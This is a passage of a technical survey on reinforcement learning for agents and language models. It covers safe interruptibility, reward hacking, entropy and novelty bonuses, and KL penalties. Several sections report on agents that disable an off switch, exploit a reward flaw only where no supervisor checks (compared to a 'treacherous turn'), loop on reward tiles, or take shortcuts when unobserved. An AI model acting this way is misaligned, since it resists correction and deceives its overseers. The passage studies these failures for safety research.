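This indifference depended on how the training program recorded interruptions. At the interruption cell, the agent tried to go left, but the supervisor made it move up into a wall instead. The program had to record the action as "up". If it had recorded "left", the data would have shown that going left leaves the agent stuck, and Q-learning would have treated the interruption as part of the environment.

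Orseau and Armstrong (2016) developed the theory behind this test in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry in boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in. The designers want the robot to prefer the outdoor work, but the interruptions give it a reason to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if its policy approaches the one that would be best without interruptions, even when it is interrupted during training.

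"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that interruptions don't stop Q-learning from eventually learning the policy that would be best without them, provided the environment is finite and the agent can get from any state to any other. Ordinary Sarsa lacks this property, but a simple modification gives it the property. The proof for Q-learning also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which it can't do if interruptions always prevent some of them. The agent must therefore sometimes carry on after someone has pressed the stop button, though the chance of this shrinks towards zero during training. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but it is a serious drawback if the button is meant to prevent accidents.

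### Which algorithms ignore changes to their actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the whisky result depends on which next action the agent uses in its learning update. Leike and colleagues had attributed it to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. The paper studies environments where the action carried out can differ from the one the policy chose, whether because of a supervisor, a damaged motor or whisky. It compares two versions of Sarsa, both on-policy. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the next action that was actually carried out, while "virtual Sarsa" draws the next action from the agent's unmodified policy. Virtual Sarsa ignores the changes to its actions, as Q-learning does, even though Q-learning is off-policy.

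They also tested evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and keep those that earn more in total. This method doesn't rely on any assumption about which action comes next, so it can learn to avoid any change that reduces the reward.

One test involves imperfect oversight. The agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. In either place, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, for a reward of −3.

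| Algorithm | Whisky | Off switch | Behaviour under oversight | Average reward under oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Drinks | Leaves it on | Chooses reality, exploits the flaw in both places | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Drinks | Leaves it on | Chooses reality, exploits the flaw in both places | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Avoids | Disables it | Chooses the simulation, exploits the flaw in both places | 0.6 |
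| Evolution strategies | Avoids | Disables it | Chooses reality, exploits the flaw only there | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% chance of ending up in the place the agent didn't choose. An agent that chose reality and completed the task properly in both places would earn 1.8 on average. Evolution strategies earned more by behaving well only in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent hides its behaviour until the supervisor can no longer stop it. They argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

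Empirical Sarsa falls between the two extremes because it accounts for changes to later actions but not to the current one. It therefore avoids reality, where it expects the supervisor to intervene, but doesn't learn to look honest in the simulation.

No algorithm in the table gives the desired result for both the whisky and the off switch. Designers can get both if they decide in advance which changes to its actions the agent should ignore. For the whisky, they could record the action the agent chose instead of the random one that replaced it. Q-learning would then treat the randomness as part of the environment and learn to avoid the flask. For the off switch, they would record the action carried out. But they must know about each kind of change beforehand, and recording the chosen action doesn't work if the change depends on the agent's whole policy, as it does under the simulated oversight.

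The convergence proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, not neural networks. Even in these small worlds, individual runs of virtual Sarsa switched between the two strategies on the off switch. Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on a small task that made its policy's preferred actions less likely to occur. REINFORCE behaved differently from all four algorithms in the table, and they leave explaining this to future work. This limits what the results imply for language models, which are usually trained with other policy-gradient methods, such as PPO.

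### Language models in the same grid worlds

Two papers from 2026 ran versions of these tests on language models. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which had to write out all their moves in advance. The prompt described the whisky as an item worth 5 and didn't mention random moves. With a fixed prompt, both models took the item in every run and scored 1, which is 5 for the item minus 1 for each of four steps. They never reached the gold because the random moves ruined their plans.

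Without changing the models' weights, Gallego then let them review the results of three attempts and rewrite their own instructions. After one round, both walked around the whisky and scored 44 or very close to it. They learned this from the reward alone, with no warning that the whisky was dangerous. As in Sarsa, they judged a plan by what actually happened, including the random moves.

In the off-switch test, Claude took the longer route to press the button when its prompt was fixed, and reviewing its rewards didn't change this. It stopped when Gallego added a signal that marked pressing the button as dangerous. Gemini's results varied too much between runs to show a clear pattern.

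In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tried entropy bonuses when training smaller models in some of these grid worlds. They also tested four larger models without any training on the task. The models chose one move at a time, from a prompt that showed the grid and the four possible moves but did not explain the rewards or the whisky. They describe the whisky test as nearly solved, with GPT-5-mini scoring highest, at an average of 47.9.

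That score is too high for a model that avoids the whisky, since the detour earns at most 44, so GPT-5-mini must have drunk it in many episodes. Its scores varied little within each run, with a standard deviation of three to four points, but random moves would have made them vary widely. The figures would fit a model that scored 51 in about half the episodes by drinking the whisky and then walking straight to the gold. This suggests that drinking did not randomise the model's later moves in this version of the test. The other three models averaged between 43.8 and 45.1, so they probably avoided the whisky most of the time, though not necessarily because they understood what it would do.

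On the off-switch task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 out of a possible 42 in uninterrupted episodes. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an object to collect. When the supervisor stopped it there, it concluded that it had picked the object up. The score therefore doesn't show that it would accept an interruption it recognised.

In these tests, the experimenters or the environment controlled the randomness. Jang and colleagues (2026) study exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately narrows its own exploration to influence the outcome of its training.

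## What happens when language models are rewarded for randomness, novelty or confidence?

An entropy bonus can keep a language model from settling too early on a few answers, but only within a narrow range of coefficients. A smaller coefficient has almost no effect, and a larger one makes the model write nonsense. The model may pick thousands of tokens in one response, each from a vocabulary of about 150,000, most of which make no sense at any given point. One common version of the novelty bonus has no effect under the usual KL penalty. Rewards for confidence can raise accuracy without anyone checking the answers, but they reward confident mistakes as much as confident correct answers.

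### Why training makes a model more certain

RLVR tends to make a language model almost deterministic, an effect researchers call entropy collapse. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, measured it while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO. This algorithm samples a group of answers to each problem, then makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The model's entropy started at about 0.25 nats per token, dropped sharply within the first 50 training steps and soon came close to zero.

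Whether an update raises or lowers entropy depends on which tokens it favours. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33 nats. Raising the likelier token to 95% lowers entropy to 0.20, while raising the other to 20% increases it to 0.50. A model mostly samples tokens it already favours, so the first kind of update is more common. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that reinforcing a response lowers entropy and penalising it raises entropy, as long as the response was likely enough to begin with. In the paper's experiments, these two effects did not cancel, even though GRPO's advantages average zero within each group, because the model was consistently more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

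Collapse matters because the model learns from differences between its own samples. If every answer to a problem is the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, its accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition was 9.9% after 100,000 training samples and 9.4% after 400,000. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that standard training also reduced pass@8, the share of problems a model solves at least once in eight attempts.

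But entropy is an imperfect guide to how many problems a model can still solve. Xu and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO, which makes eight updates from each batch of answers, with a version that makes only one. Entropy collapsed in both, yet the single-update version solved more of the AIME 2024 problems whether it had 8, 16, 32 or 64 attempts. Some researchers regard falling entropy as a normal trade-off for better performance. Others have tried to prevent it, and the entropy bonus was the obvious tool because it had worked for robots and games.

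### Many tokens, few good ones

The bonus doesn't depend on which tokens make sense. Having many equally bad options works like an extra reward for choosing one of them, as with the duplicate "right" moves in the four-room grid. For 150,000 such tokens, this extra reward is 11.9α.

Suppose one token is right and earns a reward of 1, while all the others ruin the answer and earn 0. The table shows how much probability the best policy under the entropy objective gives to those other tokens.

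| Entropy coefficient α | Ten ruinous options | 150,000 ruinous options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05% | 87% |
| 0.08 | 0.004% | 36% |
| 0.05 | under 0.001% | 0.03% |

A coefficient of 0.1 is therefore harmless with ten bad options and disastrous with 150,000. The safe level also depends on how often the model succeeds. If it would otherwise solve the problem only 10% of the time, a token that ruins the answer lowers expected reward by just 0.1, and a coefficient of 0.01 is enough to put 87% of the probability on such tokens. These figures are only a guide to real training, which takes small steps and often rescales rewards.

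An entropy bonus can also do more harm during training than the optimum of the objective implies. The entropy term acts on the whole vocabulary at every step, while the reward provides information only about the tokens the model sampled. When all the answers in a GRPO group earn the same reward, the advantages are zero, so the reward does nothing to offset the entropy bonus.

### How small leaks add up

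Even a small probability ε of picking a ruinous token at each step can spoil a long response. If the model can't recover from such a token, a response of T tokens stays clean with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε at 0.1%, about 97% of 32-token responses stay clean, but only 60% of 512-token responses and 2% of 4,096-token responses do. To keep 90% of 4,096-token responses clean, ε would have to be below 0.003%.

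Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) proposed this explanation in *TRE* and tested whether entropy bonuses do more harm as responses get longer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using PPO with entropy coefficients of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, and varied the maximum length of its responses. One task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. With a limit of 32 tokens, the two smaller coefficients improved accuracy, while 0.01 reduced it by 30.0 percentage points. With a limit of 512 tokens, even the smallest coefficient no longer helped, and 0.01 reduced accuracy by 64.1 points, from 64.12% without a bonus to almost zero.

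The pattern was similar on MATH, a set of competition problems. The smaller coefficients helped with a limit of 512 tokens, but every coefficient hurt once the limit reached 4,096.

A mild bonus did little harm, however. With a limit of 8,192 tokens on MATH, a coefficient of 0.001 lowered accuracy from 57.04% to 56.64%. A leak of 0.1% per token would have ruined nearly every response of that length, so either the leak was far smaller, most responses were much shorter than the limit, or the model recovered from many of its mistakes. The formula explains why length makes a bonus riskier, but it doesn't predict the size of the loss. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the same coefficient raised accuracy slightly on both tasks.

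### A bonus that runs away

The opposite of collapse is entropy explosion, in which entropy keeps growing and the model's text becomes incoherent. Xu and colleagues added an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01, which prevented collapse at first. But after about 400 steps, entropy began to rise uncontrollably and responses became much longer.

The table compares this with other ways of training the same model. The middle column is average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The last column is pass@32 on AIME 2024, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

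| Training method | Average accuracy | AIME 2024, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus of 0.01 | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| One update per batch, balanced for entropy | 52.4% | 62.4% |

The bonus raised average accuracy and lowered pass@32, the reverse of what designers would expect from a reward for randomness. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the drop is about three problems, but pass@32 also fell on the three other benchmarks where the researchers measured it. One of their figures looks unreliable because it shows the model trained with the bonus solving fewer problems in 16 attempts than in 8, which can't happen if the 16 include the 8. They also evaluated the best checkpoint from each run, which would understate the effect of the bonus's late explosion.

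Pass@32 may have dropped because token entropy doesn't measure variety of ideas. A model can earn the bonus by phrasing the same wrong method in many ways, or by rambling after it has reached an answer. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that entropy regularisation tended to lengthen responses in several earlier studies. It also describes the same narrow range of useful coefficients, with little effect below it and explosion above it.

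### Why randomness doesn't stop reward hacking

Çağatan and Zhao tested whether more exploration would lead a model away from reward hacking and towards the behaviour its designers wanted. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in four text-based grid worlds. In one, a boat race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The designers want it to complete laps, but the models learned to step back and forth over a single tile. In another, taking a shortcut brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present, though the designers want the agent to avoid it at all times. The models learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

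An entropy coefficient of 0.01 did not change these strategies. At 0.1, the models produced incoherent text and their rewards fluctuated at large negative values. The published account describes these runs but does not give their figures. A prompt encouraging the models to explore delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it.

The two failures have different causes. In the boat race, completing laps would have earned a reward of about 50, compared with 22 for the models' trick, so a model that tried a full lap could have learned to prefer it. But random variation in individual tokens rarely produces a full lap. If a lap took eight moves and the model had an even chance of making each one correctly, it would finish one lap in 256 attempts on average. Çağatan and Zhao argue that the model needs to commit to a different course for many steps, which token-level randomness doesn't make it do.

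More exploration wouldn't have helped in the absent supervisor example. A model that tried both routes would still earn more training reward by taking the shortcut. An entropy bonus can help a model find a higher-scoring strategy, but it doesn't raise the score of the strategy the designers prefer.

In RLHF, an entropy bonus has a further weakness, because a reward model often makes its worst errors on unusual text. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained models from the Pythia family to summarise posts, replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The reward for response y to prompt x was

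reward model's score − (β/|y|) log π(y|x)

where |y| is the number of tokens. Dividing by length matters, since −log π(y|x) adds up over tokens and would otherwise pay the model to keep writing.

The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised at every entropy coefficient tested when trained at a learning rate that works well with a KL penalty. At a learning rate ten times lower, it became stable, and a judge model preferred its summaries to the reference ones about half the time, compared with 30–35% before reinforcement learning. But it did about as well with the entropy coefficient at zero, so the bonus doesn't explain the gain. With 2.8 billion parameters, no version beat the starting model, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

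Entropy rose during training in the runs that overoptimised, while in the successful ones it declined and levelled off. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that entropy makes reward hacking worse, but the correlation alone doesn't establish that, because a model that drifts into strange text may become more random as a result. Either way, the bonus rewards the rise in entropy. Çağatan and Akgün also show that SimPO, a successful method that learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses, can be derived from an entropy objective. SimPO never trains on text the model has just generated, which may be why it avoids the problem.

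### Better-aimed bonuses

One remedy is to reward randomness only among the model's most probable tokens. Huang and colleagues take the smallest set of tokens that together have 99% of the probability, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, and reward the entropy of that distribution. The bonus is zero if a single token already has 99%. Huang and colleagues also multiply the bonus by log 150,000 divided by the logarithm of the set's size, to keep its scale comparable with ordinary entropy. This factor is about 17 for a set of two tokens.

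With a coefficient of 0.001, this version raised the small model's accuracy on Countdown from 64.12% to 66.96% and on MATH from 57.04% to 58.28%. Extending the set of tokens to cover 99.9% of the probability reduced Countdown accuracy to 65.7%. A fixed set of the top two tokens did better than a set of five or ten, but it made training unstable on Countdown, perhaps because it pushes the model to give probability to a second token even where only one is right.

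The largest gain, from 3.24 to 3.88, came on a task where a reward model scored helpfulness. This result is harder to interpret because the same reward model supplied the scores for both training and evaluation, there was no KL penalty, and the reward model's scores on its own training data went no higher than 4.0. The gain could reflect better answers or overoptimisation, and Huang and colleagues exclude reward hacking from their study.

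Other remedies change which tokens the model learns from. One method updates only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, on the theory that reasoning branches at these tokens. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, the small model lost 1.3 points on Countdown with this method and the larger one gained 0.56. Another method applies a strong KL penalty to the 20% of tokens most responsible for the fall in entropy. With it, the small model scored 66.5% on Countdown, nearly as high as with the restricted bonus.

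A third option is to cap the bonus. Luo and colleagues describe a method that adds a token's entropy to its advantage, but never more than a fixed fraction of the advantage's size. If that fraction is a half, the bonus can raise the advantage of a token in a wrong answer from −1 to at most −0.5, which reduces the penalty but doesn't turn it into a reward.

They wanted shorter reasoning, but found that penalising length made entropy collapse faster, which hurt accuracy on hard problems. Their own method therefore makes the entropy coefficient five times as large for problems on which the model's past accuracy was below average. It also penalises correct answers for being longer than the shortest correct answer so far. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 50.6% accuracy with 10,382 tokens per answer to 53.8% with 6,824. An ordinary length penalty gave 50.2% with 9,517 tokens.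 The two methods differ in their length penalty as well as their entropy bonus, so the comparison doesn't show how much the bonus contributed. If followed literally, the published schedule would also make the entropy coefficient negative halfway through training, after which the entropy term would reward certainty.

### Steering entropy without a bonus

Designers can also control entropy by changing the weight of individual updates. Xu and colleagues estimate whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then multiply the updates that raise it by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ. They choose λ so that the total increase and decrease cancel. If the decreases add up to 3 and the increases to 1, λ is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5. This is the balanced method in the table above. The fairest comparison is with single-update GRPO, which it beat by 2.3 points. Fixing λ at its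 average value during training scored 49.8%, no better than leaving the updates alone, so the benefit seems to depend on adjusting λ for each batch.

Li, Wang and colleagues go further and let the designer set the entropy curve in advance. When entropy falls below the target range, their method leaves out answers with positive advantages, so the model learns only from its worse answers. When entropy rises above the range, the method leaves out answers with negative advantages. It adds nothing to the reward and corrects entropy within a few steps.

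With the entropy target fixed at 0.5 nats, training became unstable after about 200,000 samples. By then the model was getting most problems right, so few wrong answers remained to push entropy back up. A target that declined linearly from 0.6–0.7 nats to 0.1–0.2 worked best and kept accuracy improving beyond 400,000 samples. On three mathematics benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 53.5% with this method, 47.2% with plain GRPO and 47.0% with an ordinary entropy bonus. The declining target resembles the schedules designers use for exploration rewards, but it sets the entropy itself and lets the strength of the correction vary.

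### Clipping rules have their own effect

A common safeguard in PPO and GRPO changes entropy even when there is no entropy term. It limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. Once the ratio of the new probability to the old one leaves a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2, the algorithm removes the incentive for further change.

This range affects common and rare tokens differently, even though it looks symmetrical. The upper limit never restrains a token at 90%, because a ratio of 1.2 would take it above 100%, but a token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%. The upper limit therefore mainly restrains rare tokens that the reward favours, which lowers entropy. When the reward disfavours a token, the lower limit stops its probability from falling further once it has dropped by a fifth, which tends to raise entropy.

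Park and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping on entropy by giving models random rewards. These rewards contain no information, so the average update would be zero without clipping. With the usual clipping limits, entropy fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Tightening the lower limit raised entropy and tightening the upper limit lowered it, as their theory predicts. The theory depends on a condition that can fail in principle, but the condition held throughout the training runs they checked.

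With real rewards, training pushes entropy down more strongly. Park and colleagues removed the limit on increases in a token's probability and limited decreases to 15% instead of 20%. This kept entropy roughly level, but an even tighter limit on decreases could make it grow out of control. The better-balanced settings preserved pass@8 without reducing average accuracy.

Two training runs with the same reward and the same entropy bonus can end with very different entropy because their clipping limits differ. This makes it harder to tell from any experiment whether an entropy bonus kept a model exploratory, or whether the reward made it certain.

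### Rewarding novelty

Novelty bonuses are meant to help a language model find good responses that random sampling would probably miss because the current model gives them a tiny probability. If these responses are never sampled, the reward model doesn't learn how good they are. The usual solution is optimism, which means overrating responses whose quality is uncertain so that the model tries them.

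Several methods add optimism while training the reward model. Their training objective combines fit to human preferences with a bonus for the highest score that any policy could achieve under the reward model, where the score is the reward minus the KL penalty. The designers hoped that the reward model would then give high rewards to responses that no one had yet compared. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that under the usual KL penalty, training with this bonus in its exact form leads to the same set of policies as training without it.

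In the single-choice formula, the highest achievable score is β log Z, which rises if the reward model adds the same number to every response's reward. Preference data and the best policy depend only on differences between rewards. The reward model can therefore increase the bonus by raising all rewards equally, without favouring unexplored responses.

With some other penalties, the bonus has the opposite of its intended effect. The table shows the bonus after the reward is rewritten in terms of the policy, with constants omitted.

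| Penalty | What the bonus amounts to | Policy that scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π₀), the usual one | A constant | All policies score the same |
| KL(π₀‖π), the opposite direction | Average of log(π/π₀) over the reference's responses | A copy of the reference |
| Hellinger distance | Average of √(π/π₀) over the reference's responses | A copy of the reference |

Suppose the reference policy gives one response 90% of the time and another 10%. The bonus in the second row is then 0 for a policy that copies the reference, −0.37 for one that splits evenly between the two responses, and −1.76 for one that reverses the proportions. The paper's summary describes earlier bonuses collectively as favouring responses that are already likely under the reference model. This is true of the last two rows, but for the usual KL penalty the proof shows only that the bonus is useless.

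Li, Oh and Li propose a replacement that penalizes the policy for putting probability on responses the reference often gives. In its simplest form, the bonus is the negative of the policy's average probability for responses sampled from the reference. In the same example, the policy that copies the reference gets −0.82, the even split gets −0.50 and the reversed policy gets −0.18.

In tests on general instructions with a KL penalty, the new bonus raised Mistral's win rate against its starting model from 78.4% to between 79.7% and 81.0%, depending on the version. Earlier optimistic methods scored between 77.6% and 79.7%. The earlier methods can have some effect despite the proof because they use approximations that depart from the exact bonus. The new bonus changed variety only slightly, with the share of distinct two-word sequences in the sampled responses at 27.0% without it and between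 26.9% and 27.4% with it.

The benefit was larger where good answers were rare. The researchers trained on about 12,000 mathematics problems that the reference model had failed to solve in two attempts. Across three benchmarks, the average share of problems solved in 16 attempts rose from 56.9% to about 62%. For practical reasons, they applied the bonus only to rejected responses, so some of the gain may come from pushing the model harder away from wrong answers rather than drawing it towards unfamiliar answers.

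Low probability under the reference model is a poor measure of novelty by itself. A random string of tokens is as unlikely as an original idea, and it never repeats, so a model rewarded directly for unlikely text could keep producing random strings, much as the agent keeps watching an endlessly changing television. This method relies on the preference data and the KL penalty to rule out nonsense.

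### Rewarding confidence

Some researchers have instead rewarded models for being certain, which requires no answer key. The reward can be for low entropy or for agreeing with the answer the model gives most often. Park et al. cite three methods from 2025 (Zhao et al., Agarwal et al. and Gao et al.) as part of a line of work in which models improved on benchmarks without informative outside rewards.

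Suppose a model faces 100 mathematics problems. On 70 of them, its most common answer is right, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 20% of the time but gives a particular wrong answer more often. On average, it gets 48 problems right at the first attempt. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it gets 70 right without having learned any new mathematics. It can also no longer solve the other 30, however many attempts it makes.

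If a model is rewarded for consistent or confident answers, it can answer "0" to every problem and earn at least as much as a model that is right 70% of the time, because its answers are perfectly consistent and have no entropy. Early in training, the easiest way to become more consistent may be to settle on correct answers that the model already gives some of the time. But the objective doesn't reward those answers more than a constant one, so accuracy can rise and later fall while the reward keeps improving. This is overoptimisation, with the model's confidence as the proxy for accuracy.

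The experiments with random rewards suggest that the gains depend on what the model had already learned. Shao and colleagues (2025) found that such rewards clearly improved Qwen models at mathematics but did little or nothing for Llama and Olmo. Park and colleagues later attributed the improvement to falling entropy. But entropy fell in all three families, so lower entropy can't be enough by itself to improve a model. It helps when the model's most likely answers are better than its average ones.

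After seeing entropy rise in their overoptimised RLHF runs, Çağatan and Akgün tried adding a reward for confidence. In a 1-billion-parameter model, this prevented overoptimisation and produced competitive summaries, even at the higher learning rate that had ruined every run with an entropy bonus. Training was unstable with 2.8 billion parameters. Depending on the setting, the confidence term either restrained the model so much that learning stalled or let it overoptimise again.

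## What does a KL penalty make a language model prefer?

When several responses earn the same reward, a KL penalty makes a language model prefer the ones its reference model was already likely to give. When rewards differ, the coefficient β determines how much extra reward an unlikely response needs to be preferred over a likely one. Many training runs use such a small β that a slight difference in reward can outweigh a very large difference in the reference model's probabilities, so researchers disagree about whether the penalty keeps responses varied. Some common implementations also optimize a different penalty from the intended one, or none at all.

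### The reward as evidence

For a whole response y, the best policy has the same form as for a single choice:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as Bayesian updating in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference π₀ is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence the reward provides about each response, and π* is the posterior. A smaller β makes the reward count as stronger evidence.

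Without the penalty, a model that always gives the highest-scoring response is optimal. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would be true even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly. But a designer who trains a model to write stories doesn't want the same story every time, however good it is.

The Bayesian reading separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. For example, if a chatbot must never swear, the target could be the reference distribution with swearing removed and the other probabilities scaled up. Designers could reach that target without reinforcement learning, by sampling from the reference and discarding any response that swears. But Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why reward rises roughly in line with the square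 root of the KL divergence during RLHF, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022.

No amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero, but language models rarely assign zero probability because their output layer gives every token some probability. A nearly deterministic reference can still disrupt learning. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes a test with a reference whose average action earned 60% of the best possible performance. As the researchers narrowed the spread of actions around that average, the penalty and its gradients exploded, and learning slowed or stopped.

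### How much a small reward gap matters

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β)

The last factor shows how far a difference in reward shifts the odds. For a gap of 0.1, it takes these values:

| β | Factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ |

At β = 0.01, the trained policy favors a response whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's unless the reference makes the other more than 22,000 times as likely. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. The paper also uses the formula to predict when a policy would switch between two good answers. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but was about 6.7 times less likely under the reference.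 The formula predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and in the paper's simulation the preferred answer changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

If two responses have equal rewards, the factor is 1 at every β. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a familiar method 9% of the time, solves it by an unusual method 1% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 90% of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

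| Policy | Familiar method | Unusual method | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 21% | 2.3% | 77% |
| Best policy, β = 0.2 | 85% | 9.4% | 6% |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0.04% |

The familiar method stays nine times as likely as the unusual one throughout, and lowering β further can't reduce that ratio, even though the unusual method has become ten times as common as it was before training.

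### Does the penalty keep responses varied?

Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty explains how RLHF preserves the original model's fluency and diversity. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the best policy can't collapse, because it keeps some probability on every option the reference model could produce. But an answer that appears once in 22,000 responses still has some probability, and it adds almost nothing to the variety a user sees.

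In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found experimental support for the penalty. They trained a very small language model to find paths through a random network of 100 nodes. The model first learned from example paths, then from a reward of 1 for each valid path. Without a KL penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on the training problems, but it produced fewer and fewer different correct paths in 100 attempts at each problem, until it produced only one. Its accuracy on new problems also declined. With the penalty, it kept producing varied paths but was less accurate on the training problems. A stronger penalty increased both effects.

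Variety kept falling after accuracy was perfect because of sampling noise. Even when every path earns the same reward of 1, each sampled path becomes slightly more likely, and so more likely to be sampled again. Wang and colleagues prove that, on average, this never moves the policy closer to an even spread over the correct choices. Their basic algorithm doesn't subtract an average reward. GRPO does, so the drift would stop once every answer in a group was correct, because the advantages would all be zero. Variety could still disappear before then.

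They conclude that the penalty preserves diversity if the starting model is reasonably capable. If the starting model isn't, the penalty also discourages valid choices that it rarely makes.

GX-Chen and colleagues object that under common settings the best policy is narrow, so better optimisation wouldn't help. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The best policy would have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, these runs became narrower than the best policy, so sampling noise probably also contributed to the narrowing.

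Their remedy, MARA, raises the reward of each good response by β times the logarithm of how many times less likely it is than the most likely good response. With β = 0.1, the reward for the unusual method in the table would be 1 + 0.1 × ln 9 = 1.22, and the best policy would use both methods equally often. A correct answer in odd wording gets the same bonus, because the bonus depends only on how unlikely the good response is.

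MARA preserved both numbers in many of the runs. In a chat test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with MARA produced an average of 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of response, compared with 3.9 after similar training without MARA and 4.0 before training. A measure of how much the responses differed in meaning stayed below its starting value with both methods.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also traces mode collapse to the objective, but specifically to the reward term, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that outcomes are no longer reinforced more just because they are common. A KL penalty could then keep the model near its reference without also having to prevent collapse.

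The two sides mostly make different comparisons. Wang and colleagues compare training with and without a penalty, while GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether the best policy under a penalty covers all the good answers. A penalty can slow the loss of variety and still allow most of that loss.

### Reverse and forward KL

The usual penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π‖π₀), which averages over the trained policy's responses and so mainly penalises new behaviour. The forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), averages over the reference policy's responses and mainly penalises dropping old behaviour. It therefore gives a smaller penalty than the reverse KL for taking up a rare action and a larger one for nearly dropping a common one.

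With a forward KL penalty, the best policy is

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The table shows how often the best policy takes an action with a reward of 1, when the reference takes it 1% of the time and the alternative earns 0.

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 51% |
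| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Compared with the reverse KL, the forward KL allows a larger move towards the rare action when β is large and keeps more of the old behaviour when β is small, but it doesn't guarantee variety. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the total probability of all strategies other than the best one is at most β divided by the gap between the best reward and the next. With β = 0.001 and a gap of 0.1, that limit is 1%. When rewards are equal, the forward KL preserves the reference's probability ratios, as the reverse KL does.

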